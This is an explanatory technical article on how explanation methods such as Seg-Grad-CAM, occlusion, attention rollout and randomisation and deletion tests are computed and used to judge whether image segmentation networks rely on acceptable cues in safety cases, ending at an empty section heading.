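# Explanation methods in the safety and robustness evaluation of image segmentation models

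## What a segmentation network does and why overlap scores are not enough

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation network returns a second picture of the same size in which one colour stands for road, another for pavement and another for pedestrians. Car makers use such networks to find free road, hospitals to outline tumours and organs, and factories to mark cracks. Engineers usually test a network by comparing its output with outlines that people have drawn. That comparison shows how accurate the network's outlines are, but not what in the image the network relied on to produce them. Explanation methods are procedures for finding that out.

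### From image to mask

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. For every pixel the network computes one raw score, or logit, per class. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the logit for class c at that pixel, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits at one pixel are 2 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pixel is labelled "road", the class with the highest value. The labels of all pixels form the mask. The formula does not guarantee that a network is right two times in three when it outputs 0.67, even though the softmax values look like probabilities.

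Several designs produce this kind of output. In an encoder-decoder network such as U-Net, the encoder condenses the image into coarse feature maps and the decoder expands these back to full size. A transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between any two of them, however far apart. A promptable model, such as Meta's Segment Anything (2023), takes a click or a box along with the image and returns a mask of whatever the prompt indicates. In all of these, a pixel's label can depend on parts of the image well outside the object. This often helps, since a grey patch on its own could be road, wall or sky, but it also means that a network can label an object correctly because of something next to it.

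### What IoU and Dice measure

Let T be the set of pixels that truly belong to a class and P the set that the network assigned to it. The two common scores are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Dice = 2 |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). Take an image of four by four pixels with an object two pixels high and three wide, and a network that draws the right shape one pixel too far to the right:

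| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | missed | correct | correct | extra |
| Row 3 | missed | correct | correct | extra |
| Row 4 | – | – | – | – |

The masks share 4 pixels and together cover 8, so IoU is 4/8 = 0.50. Each mask has 6 pixels, so Dice is 8/12 = 0.67. Dice equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU) and is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, so a Dice score in one paper can't be compared directly with an IoU score in another. Both scores are stricter than pixel accuracy. In this example 12 of 16 pixels are right, but if the same object were in a 100 × 100 pixel image, accuracy would rise to 99.96 percent while IoU stayed at 0.50.

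A person draws the true mask T, and in medicine, two specialists often draw the edge of the same structure differently. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) describe this problem as notorious in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*. A more basic limit is that the formulas contain P and T but not the image, so two networks that produce the same masks receive the same score, even if one relied on the object and the other on its surroundings.

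### When the images change

This matters mainly because the images a network processes in practice usually differ from those in its test set. Any difference between a network's training images and the images it processes later is called distribution shift. Two kinds of shift need separate names here because they require different tests.

Covariate shift changes how images look but not what their labels mean. A stop sign in fog, the standard driving example, is still a stop sign. In a hospital, a new MRI scanner may render the same tissue with different contrast.

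Correlation shift breaks a link between a cue and a class. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, point out that image collections mostly show wild animals against vegetation and seldom on roads. A network that has learned to treat grass as part of the evidence for "deer" may therefore miss a deer on asphalt, where detection matters to a driver. Similarly, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drainage tube in the chest when they are X-rayed, so a network can learn to find the collapse by the tube and then fail on untreated patients.

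The two kinds can occur together. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the safety argument for a stop-sign detector on British roads. The detector draws boxes, not masks, but the problem is the same. The detector's data are about 52,000 images from Germany, and the developers remove the signs that do not exist in Britain. Hawkins's examples of data checks cover the camera, the sign types, the labels, the balance between classes and the weather. But Germans drive on the right and most of their signs stand on that side, so a detector could pass all these checks and still depend partly on a sign's position.

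An invented case shows how little of this an overlap score may reveal. A city trains a network to label trams and buses. In its images the trams run on rails and the buses on plain asphalt. One candidate network tells the vehicles apart by their bodies. A rival outlines any large vehicle by its edges and then picks "tram" if there are rails underneath. On test images from the same streets both reach an IoU of 0.90 for each class. Then roadworks divert the buses onto the tram lane, and the rival labels every one of them a tram. The outlines are as good as before, but the IoU for "bus" on these images is 0. (Later sections call this error a label flip.)

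Including a few diverted buses in the test set would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Suppose trams and buses cover equally many pixels, and 2 percent of the bus pixels belong to buses on rails. If the network labels those pixels as tram and gets everything else right, the IoU is 0.98 for both classes, which most teams would consider very good.

The city should test buses on rails separately, and anyone who already suspects that rails mislead the model has little need for an explanation method. The main argument for using explanations in safety work is that they could reveal misleading cues nobody has thought of. Evidence from image classification is discouraging on this point. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova cite work that questions whether explanations reveal a misleading cue when the user does not already know about it. Whether explanations do better in segmentation is an empirical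 question.

### What an evaluator needs from an explanation

Most methods in this field give post-hoc explanations. An ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability defines these as explanations that come from analysing a model after its training or development. It separates local explanations, which describe how the model arrived at a single prediction, from global ones, which describe how it arrives at predictions in general. A heatmap of the pixels that mattered for one tram is local. A finding that the network uses rails to identify trams throughout the city is global, and supporting it takes many local explanations or a different kind of method. A segmentation network makes hundreds of thousands of pixel predictions for one image, so the user has to decide whether to explain a pixel, an object or the whole mask.

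A safety evaluator then asks what evidence the network used, whether that evidence is acceptable, and whether the explanation can be believed on unfamiliar images.

A heatmap can look convincing even when it misrepresents the network. Gipiškis and colleagues report that some methods for image classifiers behave like edge detectors, tracing the contours in the picture largely regardless of the network or its training data. People also tend to prefer an appealing explanation to an accurate one that looks odd. Researchers therefore test whether a map is faithful, meaning that it marks what the network actually used, and these tests now have their own benchmarks.

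An explanation method cannot compute whether the evidence a network uses is acceptable. The survey describes a U-Net that recognised sky largely by the trees near it. This may not be a fault, since trees and sky do go together and a network that ignored context would probably be worse. There is also no agreed standard for a good segmentation explanation. It might cover the whole object or only the boundary, and the most important pixels might properly lie outside the object. For safety, the important question is whether the cue will still be there when the network is in use, and the evaluator has to know the streets or the patients to judge that. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that explanations are most useful when the segmentation is wrong. That seems right for debugging, but in the tram case the explanations needed to be checked while the masks were still correct.

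Explanations can be unreliable when they depend on unfamiliar images. Some methods cover parts of an image and record how the output changes, but a street scene with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's reaction may tell little about its ordinary behaviour. Explanations can also inherit the bias they should expose. Schwalbe and colleagues studied concept embeddings, which are small linear classifiers trained on a network's intermediate outputs to test whether it represents a concept such as "fox". Because the example images show foxes in fields, the classifier may partly learn "field". When they swapped the backgrounds in tests on more than 50 concepts and seven network architectures, they frequently found this bias, including poor performance on road scenes.

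The same study suggests locating the fault by training the classifier on randomised backgrounds. If it still fails on roads, the bias is probably in the network rather than in the example images. The experiments concern concept classifiers, not complete segmentation systems, but they give reason for caution when checking a network with a tool built from the same sort of pictures.

### Explanations in a safety case

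In regulated industries, an evaluator's findings go into a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, describes an assurance case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence in some property of a system. For AI in road vehicles, the reference document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to its introduction, the applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so the document offers principles for building an argument specific to each project.

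The stop-sign example applies such an argument to a perception component, the part of the vehicle that interprets sensor data. Hawkins starts from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis permits, and derives the requirement that the detector find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames. Hawkins then translates this requirement into a threshold of 0.90 on mean average precision, a combined score for finding, locating and naming objects. The detector must meet this threshold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness. The verification evidence includes a test with increasing artificial haze, in which the chosen model stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

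All of this measures performance, and the named conditions are almost all covariate shifts. But the verification requirements that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800 call for evidence that supports both conformity to the safety requirements and "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Labeling something "tram" because of the rails is a clear example of an unintended property, and an explanation is one of the few kinds of evidence that could address it directly. An August 2024 ISO draft lists attention or saliency maps in an annex, among training safety measures.

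Heatmaps alone provide little evidence of safety, according to Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) in *Output Type Before Quality*. They derived 19 criteria from four safety publications, including ISO/PAS 8800, and assessed whether the type of output produced by each of six classes of explanation method could meet them. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, met 2 criteria, partly met 3 and failed 14. They judged it admissible only at the verification stage. The standards call for a causal chain from a triggering condition to a hazard, which a heatmap doesn't show.

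These grades deserve some caution. The researchers, all NVIDIA employees, did the scoring themselves, and they never ran Grad-CAM, which did not fit the driving model in their trial. In that trial, a fitted causal model, from the class they ranked highest, also detected only three of seven image disturbances at the strictest statistical threshold, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed images detected all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore still see a use for correlational methods in screening for likely causes. In the tram example, a heatmap that highlights the rails would be a reason to collect pictures of buses on rails and measure the IoU on them, and the safety case would then rest mainly on that measurement.

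### A young field

Explanation methods for segmentation are recent. The first papers appeared in the late 2010s, several years after the corresponding work on image classification, and one of the earliest methods had the detection of context bias as its purpose. The 2024 survey by Gipiškis and colleagues, which they present as the first comprehensive one, sorts the methods into five families:

- Gradient-based methods compute how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the input or in an internal layer.
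- Perturbation-based methods cover parts of the image, or switch off parts of the network, and record the effect.
- Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the image that would change the output.
- Prototype-based methods compare the image with typical examples from the dataset.
- Architecture-based methods build the explanation into the network before or during training.

Most of the methods in the survey are local and post-hoc. Their evaluation was limited. Most papers relied on human judgement, and most of those only printed heatmaps side by side for the reader to judge. The known criticisms of heatmaps all came from work on classification, and the survey found no study of the limits of explanations for segmentation in particular. Such studies have since begun to appear. For example, the dissertation *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025) demonstrates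 that an attacker can make a segmentation explanation show almost anything.

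## How an explanation of a segmentation is computed

Most explanation methods for images were developed for classification. A classifier gives one score per class for the whole image, so a heatmap for "tram" explains a single number. A segmentation network gives a "tram" score for every pixel, and each of these scores could have its own heatmap. Gipiškis and colleagues consider single-pixel heatmaps impractical because a person would have to judge thousands of them for one class in one image. Researchers therefore combine the scores into one number and explain it with methods adapted from classification.

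### The region score

The evaluator picks a class c and a set of output pixels, the target region R. The region score is the network's mean score for c over those pixels:

s_c(x, R) = (1/|R|) Σ z_c(i, j), summed over all pixels (i, j) in R

Here x is the image, |R| is the number of pixels in R, and z_c(i, j) is the logit for class c at pixel (i, j). Some papers sum the logits without dividing by |R|. For a fixed region, this only multiplies the whole heatmap by a constant.

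Replacing the logits with probabilities makes a bigger difference. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) scores a region by its mean softmax probability. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a method takes gradients of this score, pixels where the network is unsure, often those along an outline, can therefore have about 25 times as much weight as pixels where it is confident. The probability of class c also falls when the logit of another class rises, even if the logit for c stays the same.

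The choice of R and c determines what an evaluator can learn from the heatmap. When a network labels the bus on tram rails "tram", setting R to the pixels of the bus and c to "tram" should show what supported the wrong label. Changing c to "bus" should show the evidence for the right label, which was too weak. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so one could also explain s_tram − s_bus directly. If R covers everything labelled "tram" in the picture, the heatmap mixes evidence from the bus with evidence from any real trams. The predicted mask leaves out whatever the network missed, so an evaluator who wants to know why half a pedestrian is missing from it needs to use the hand-drawn mask for R.

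### Gradients at the input

The plain gradient is the simplest explanation of the region score. For each input pixel, it measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly:

A(i, j) = |∂s_c(x, R) / ∂x(i, j)|

A is the attribution map, or heatmap. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives. Gipiškis takes absolute values when it doesn't matter whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class.

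A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can be close to zero at a pixel the output depends on if the network's response to that pixel has levelled off. Averaging over R adds a problem that classifiers do not have. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so opposite effects cancel. If brightening a rail pixel raises the "tram" logit in the front half of the bus and lowers it equally in the back half, the rail pixel gets a value of zero.

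Plain gradient maps are also noisy, with values that jump between neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random noise to the image N times and averaging the gradients:

A = (1/N) Σ ∂s_c(x + ε_n, R) / ∂x, with each ε_n drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²

Gipiškis used 50 noisy copies, which takes about 50 times as much computation, and found that more copies seldom gave a clearer map. For a car in a drone image, the plain gradient was already clear enough. Averaging does make the maps steadier. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much heatmaps change under small changes to the image, and SmoothGrad maps changed less than plain gradient maps on all eight networks tested. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the measured change was 0.77 for the plain gradient and 0.24 for SmoothGrad. These networks were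 classifiers rather than segmentation models, and a steady map can still be wrong. A SmoothGrad map describes the network's average behaviour near the image, and the user sets how near by choosing the noise level σ.

### Weighting feature maps

A second group of methods starts from a layer inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps F^1, F^2 and so on, coarse grids whose values show where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted it to segmentation by putting a region score in place of the classifier's single score. In their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, the weight of a feature map is the average gradient over its N positions:

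α_k = (1/N) Σ ∂s_c(x, R) / ∂F^k(u, v), summed over all positions (u, v)

A = ReLU(Σ_k α_k F^k)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only support for the class remains. The cost is again one forward and one backward pass.

The averaging discards position. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) gives the example of a region in the bottom right corner of an image. The top left corner probably had no influence on it, yet Seg-Grad-CAM applies the same weight to a feature map in both corners. Vinogradova and colleagues themselves note that, as a result, the heatmap can extend beyond a pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its score, when R is that single pixel.

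Seg-XRes-CAM keeps the gradients in place. In its simplest form it multiplies each feature map by its gradient, position by position:

A = ReLU(Σ_k ∂s_c(x, R)/∂F^k ⊙ F^k)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two grids cell by cell. An illustrative example with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells shows the difference. G1 and G2 are the gradients of the region score with respect to F1 and F2:

| Position | F1 | G1 | F2 | G2 | Seg-Grad-CAM | Seg-XRes-CAM |
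|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Lower right | 1 | 4 | 0 | −6 | 1 | 4 |

The average of G1 is 1 and the average of G2 is −1, so Seg-Grad-CAM computes F1 − F2, which is −3 at the lower left, and sets that negative value to zero. Its map peaks at the upper left, where both gradients are zero and a small change would not affect the score. Seg-XRes-CAM peaks at the lower left, which Seg-Grad-CAM leaves blank. If the rest of the network were linear, each product of gradient and activation would equal that cell's contribution to the score. Real networks are not linear, so the products only approximate these contributions.

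Hasany and colleagues also let the user average the gradients over small windows, or take the maximum in each window. A window of one cell gives the formula above, and averaging over a window the size of the whole map gives Seg-Grad-CAM. They added this option partly because the cell-by-cell maps are very fine. When they kept only the parts of an image that these maps highlighted, the network sometimes could not reproduce its original prediction. Taking the maximum in each window kept more of the image and recovered more of the prediction, but this comparison rests on a few sample images.

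Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, arrived at the cell-by-cell formula independently. For the car pixels in a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted sky, trees and parts of the road, while their version highlighted only the car. They consider their map more accurate. The algebra is a better reason to distrust Seg-Grad-CAM than this comparison, because a car-only map is what a person expects, and a safety evaluator is looking for networks that do not behave as expected.

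The results of both methods depend on the layer chosen. In the U-Net that Vinogradova and colleagues examined, early layers gave maps of edges, and the most informative maps came from the bottleneck, the narrowest part between encoder and decoder. But bottleneck maps are small, and the software has to stretch them to the size of the image. Rheude and colleagues report that the method fails when the deepest feature map is too small. This happens easily with 3D scans, which hospitals often shrink to fit into a graphics card's memory. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2026) compares several CAM variants on one network that locates crack tips in metal. The heatmaps for a single prediction differed considerably between variants, and they also changed with the layer and the definition of the score.

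### Covering patches and switching off feature maps

Occlusion needs no gradients. The evaluator covers a patch P of the image, runs the network again and records how far the region score falls:

A(P) = s_c(x, R) − s_c(x with P covered, R)

Repeating this for every patch gives a heatmap. Occlusion is easier to interpret than a gradient because it measures the effect of an actual change, but it requires one forward pass per patch. Gipiškis needed 294 passes with patches of 30 × 30 pixels and 2,752 with patches of 10 × 10, about nine times as many for a map three times as fine in each direction. Large patches miss thin structures such as poles, while small patches may have no effect if the network can use other evidence. For instance, if either wheel is enough to identify a bicycle, covering one at a time changes nothing, so both wheels look unimportant.

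Gipiškis tried covering parts of the image with grey, black and blurred patches. All three have the same weakness, which is that they make the image unlike the training data. RISE, a related method, uses random masks that each cover many parts of the image at once, and averages the results. The explanation then draws on many combinations of covered parts, but Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 masks per explanation and warn that too few produce spurious maps.

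Researchers can also measure the damage with an overlap score instead of the region score. Gipiškis computed Dice against the hand-drawn mask, while Hasany and colleagues, in their version of RISE, computed it against the network's original prediction. If that prediction was wrong, the two scores can disagree. For example, covering misleading rails may bring the output closer to the hand-drawn mask and further from the original prediction.

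Ablation-CAM applies the same idea inside the network. It sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the loss as that map's weight:

w_k = (L − L_k) / L

A = Σ_k w_k F^k

In Gipiškis's adaptation for segmentation, L is the sum of the logits for class c over the pixels that the network assigns to c, and L_k is the same sum with feature map k switched off. Each feature map requires one extra forward pass, so a U-Net layer required 256 and a layer of a larger network required 1,024. Gipiškis enlarged the U-Net's heatmap from 24 × 24 cells to 192 × 192 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 8 × 8 pixels.

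Ablation-CAM avoids gradients, but it still gives each feature map a single weight. If the score in the example above is linear with no constant term, it equals 10. Switching off F1 lowers the score by 4 and switching off F2 lowers it by 6, which gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The heatmap is then 2.2 at the upper left, 0 at the upper right, 1.8 at the lower left and 0.4 at the lower right, so it again peaks in the upper-left cell, which contributes nothing to the score. On the crack-tip network, Talies and colleagues found the gradient-based CAM methods clearly better than Ablation-CAM at picking out the pixels on which the prediction depended, though this result covers only one network and one task.

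### Why the heatmap often redraws the mask

Many published heatmaps for segmentation show a glowing object in roughly the shape of the predicted mask. Sometimes this follows from the arithmetic. The last layer of a U-Net computes each logit as a weighted sum of the feature maps at the same pixel:

z_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k F^k(i, j) + b

If someone applies Seg-Grad-CAM to these last feature maps, the gradient of the region score is w_k/|R| inside R and zero outside. Its average over all N positions is w_k/N, and the heatmap becomes

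A = ReLU(z_c − b) / N

This is the map of logits from which the network computes its mask, and it is the same for any region R. Seg-XRes-CAM gives the same logits, but only inside R. Vinogradova and colleagues observed in practice that the heatmaps looked more and more like the output mask between the bottleneck and the last layer.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses a similar set-up, with the final decoder feature maps and the predicted polyp as R. It presents the heatmap as showing what contributed to the segmentation "rather than background artifacts". With those choices, however, the heatmap would probably highlight the polyp even if the network had relied on an artifact.

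Using earlier layers does not remove the problem entirely. An object's pixels are usually the main evidence for its outline, and covering them removes the object itself. A heatmap that follows the mask may therefore well be correct, but it does not help distinguish good networks from bad ones. If the heatmaps of the two tram networks only reproduce their masks, an evaluator learns no more from them than from the IoU.

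The same caution applies to explaining errors. Gipiškis shows a peach on which a U-Net failed to find the suture line, the groove along which a machine cuts the fruit. The line is also missing from the Ablation-CAM heatmap, which Gipiškis takes as an explanation of the failure. The heatmap mostly restates the failure, although it suggests that the line was already lost in the encoder, where the heatmap came from.

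One way around this is to find out how much of the object the network needs. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) describes a method that starts from the mask, widens it until the visible part of the image is enough to reproduce the segmentation, and then uses an optimiser to remove what is unnecessary. If the wheels alone are enough for the network to segment a car, the user has learned something the mask did not show. Another option, used by grid saliency, is to keep the object unchanged and search only its surroundings.

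### Trees as evidence for sky

A heatmap can highlight regions outside the mask of the class it explains. Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, and applied Seg-Grad-CAM at the bottleneck for the class "sky". The heatmap was brightest on a tree, so it cannot simply be a copy of the sky mask. This suggests that the network uses trees to help it recognise sky, which is plausible because street trees often stand out against the sky.

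The evidence is weaker than later accounts imply. The survey by Gipiškis and colleagues treats the trees as the primary cue, but the original paper shows only one image and only suggests that tree pixels may be highly informative. R was the whole image, including the tree, so the heatmap concerns the "sky" score everywhere, not only where the network found sky. Seg-Grad-CAM can also highlight places that had no effect on the score, as the numerical example showed. A feature map that responds to foliage might affect the score only along the edge of the sky and still cause the entire tree to be highlighted.

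A direct test would be to set R to the sky pixels, cover the tree and measure how far the "sky" score falls. If the score hardly changes, the bright tree was an artifact of the method. If it falls sharply, the next step would be to test the network on streets without trees.

### Transformers and promptable models

A transformer represents each image patch by a list of numbers, called a token, and every layer uses attention to mix information between tokens. CAM methods can still treat the tokens as cells of a feature map, as Hasany and colleagues did for a medical segmentation network with a transformer encoder. This relies on each token representing its own patch, but after several layers of attention, the token for a patch of sky may carry a lot of information about trees elsewhere in the image.

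How well Grad-CAM locates an object can depend on the type of transformer. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of Grad-CAM's heat that fell inside the object's outline. It was 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on a standard vision transformer, but 0.27 on one version of EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. A random map would score 0.18. The networks were classifiers rather than segmentation models, and heat inside the outline does not prove that a map is faithful. Still, the results are a reason to check a method on each transformer, even if it has worked well on convolutional networks.

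Attention rollout uses the attention itself. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it for language models. In each layer l, a matrix W_l holds the share of attention that every token pays to every other token. Rollout averages this with the identity matrix I, because each token also passes on its own content unchanged, and multiplies the results for all L layers:

M_l = ½ (W_l + I)

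Rollout = M_L · … · M_2 · M_1

In an invented example, an image has two patches and the network has two identical layers. Patch 1 has an attention weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on patch 2, while patch 2 has a weight of 0.6 on patch 1 and 0.4 on itself. M then has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and multiplying it by itself gives (0.84, 0.16) and (0.48, 0.52). By this estimate, nearly half of the network's final representation of patch 2 came from patch 1.

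Rollout traces where information could have flowed, but not which class it supported. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, it ignores the class scores, so "tram" and "bus" would get the same map. It also requires square matrices, with the same tokens in the rows and columns. SegFormer, a widely used segmentation transformer, saves computation by merging tokens in the columns. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, its first stage has matrices of 4,096 rows and 64 columns, which rollout cannot multiply together.

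Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026), in *CanopyFormer*, worked around both limits for a SegFormer that marks forest in aerial photographs. They used only the last of its four stages, where the matrices are square, and proceeded as follows:

1. They added up the predicted probability of "forest" over the whole output, which gave one score.
2. They multiplied each attention value by the gradient of that score, set negative results to zero and averaged over the parallel attention heads. This makes the map specific to the class.
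3. They added the identity matrix, rescaled each row to sum to 1 and multiplied the matrices of the two layers in that stage.
4. They averaged over the rows and enlarged the resulting 8 × 8 grid to the full image, so that each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

For the ordinary network, the heatmap's highest values were concentrated in a corner of the image. Fernando and colleagues then trained a second network to make this map match the hand-drawn forest mask. The share of the forest that the map covered rose from 0.03 to 0.75, while the Dice score fell only from 0.874 to 0.858. But when they removed the quarter of the image with the highest map values, the forest score fell by 12.1 percent, compared with 33.0 percent when they removed randomly chosen patches. The training had made the map resemble the mask, but the map was worse than random selection at identifying what the prediction depended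 on. This may be because the map covers the interior of the forest, where neighbouring patches can substitute for each other, though they did not test this.

More elaborate methods pass the class score backwards through the attention layers using fixed rules, which must suit the type of attention. Nishankar and colleagues could apply one such method, AttnLRP, to only one of their seven transformers because its published rules did not cover the others. The plain gradient and occlusion need only an input and a score, so they are not restricted in this way.

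Promptable models add another input, the prompt. Segment Anything has an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a small decoder that combines them. *SAMRefiner* (2025) describes how the prompt and image modify each other in the decoder before it computes the mask. The mask therefore depends on the click or box as well as the image, but a heatmap over the image does not show the prompt's effect. An evaluator could move the click slightly and check whether the mask and heatmap stay the same. The model can also return three masks for one prompt, so the user must decide which one to explain. The current version, SAM 3, accepts short phrases as prompts. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) shows an image in which the model's mask for "shadow" also covers a dark sofa. A heatmap that highlighted the same area as this mask would not show whether the model had relied on darkness.

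Some recent work explains such models through their internal features. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on network that rewrites each token as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. *SegCompass* (2026) builds one into a segmentation model that follows written instructions, expanding 4,096 numbers per token to 65,536 possible features. *CFM* (2026) uses the features to rank the concepts behind each patch's label, multiplying each concept's strength in the patch by its similarity to the label's text. For a bus wrongly labelled "tram", the list might include "rails", which is easier to act on than a bright patch on a heatmap. But the list describes only the last step, from the patch's features to its label. The "rails" feature may be active in a patch that shows no rails, because attention brought in information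 from elsewhere, and tracing that information to its source still requires a gradient or an occlusion test.

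## Tests of whether explanation maps are faithful

A proper test of whether a heatmap is faithful changes the network or the image and measures the effect. Looking at the heatmap is not enough, because a person who sees a highlighted bus can tell that the image contains a bus, but not how the network used it. Hasany and colleagues nevertheless supported Seg-XRes-CAM by visually comparing its heatmaps with those of RISE.

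### Randomising the network

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests for image classifiers on this idea. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. In the label test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can reach more than 95 percent accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but it learns no real connection between images and labels.

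The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised. An engineer debugging a network with Guided Backpropagation would therefore see much the same maps even if the network had learned nothing.

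Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original. The outline remained because of the multiplication. For example, a handwritten digit on a black background has pixel values of zero everywhere except on the digit, so the product shows the digit whatever the gradient is.

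Even a plain gradient can trace edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a very small network, which applies one 3 × 3 filter w across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

l(x) = Σ ReLU((w ∗ x)(i, j))

Each pixel away from the border affects nine filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the positive ones. In a uniform patch, either all nine outputs are positive or none are, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Along an edge, only some outputs are positive, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore appears in the heatmap even if the filter weights w are random.

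The result of a randomisation test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight-randomisation test with images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because the trained network's maps highlighted the right object and the random network's maps did not. LeGrad, a newer heatmap method for transformers, failed the test in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026). Randomising only the last block of a transformer changed the predicted class in a third to two thirds of the images, but the heatmaps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals.

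In segmentation, a heatmap can pass the weight-randomization test and still give an evaluator no information beyond the mask. For example, Seg-Grad-CAM at the last layer of a U-Net reproduces the map of logits, as the previous section showed. Randomizing the weights changes the logits, and therefore the heatmap, so it would pass.

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) is one of the few segmentation studies to run a weight test, alongside other checks on 47 patients. It also found that the share of heatmap intensity inside the lesion rose with the Dice score (rank correlation 0.405). Heatmaps that only followed the predicted masks would also show this pattern, since a better mask has more of its area inside the lesion.

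### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. The tester covers the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and records how far the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels, and records how far the score rises. In classification, researchers usually cover or restore pixels in many steps, plot the score against the share of pixels covered or restored, and report the area under the curve.

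The amount removed at each step can decide the result. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with enormous images in which the evidence may cover less than 0.01 percent of the area. If the steps are evenly spaced, the first step removes all the evidence, and the curve cannot show whether the heatmap ranked that evidence first. A street scene has a milder version of this problem if the evidence for a distant pedestrian is a few dozen pixels.

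Sakib and colleagues adapted deletion and insertion to segmentation by measuring the region score and separating pixels inside the target region R from those outside it. They cover the top 20 percent of the pixels inside R with the average colour and compute the target deletion drop:

D_in = (s − s_in) / s

Here s is the region score of the intact image and s_in the score after covering. They then do the same with the top 20 percent of the pixels outside R, which gives the off-target drop, D_out = (s − s_out) / s. Leakage compares the two:

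Leakage = |D_out| / |D_in|

Suppose the region score for a bus is 0.90. It falls to 0.50 when the tester covers the top pixels inside the bus, and to 0.81 when the tester covers those outside it. The target deletion drop is 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, and the off-target drop is 0.09/0.90 = 0.10. Leakage is the off-target drop divided by the target drop, or 0.09/0.40 = 0.225. Sakib and colleagues treat a large target drop and low leakage as good.

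They also measure insertion gain and stability. For insertion gain, they start from an image of uniform colour, restore the top 20 percent of the pixels inside R and record how much the region score rises. Stability is the average correlation between the heatmap of the original image and the heatmaps of copies altered slightly by noise, a small change in brightness or contrast, blur, or a horizontal flip.

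### Four methods on three networks

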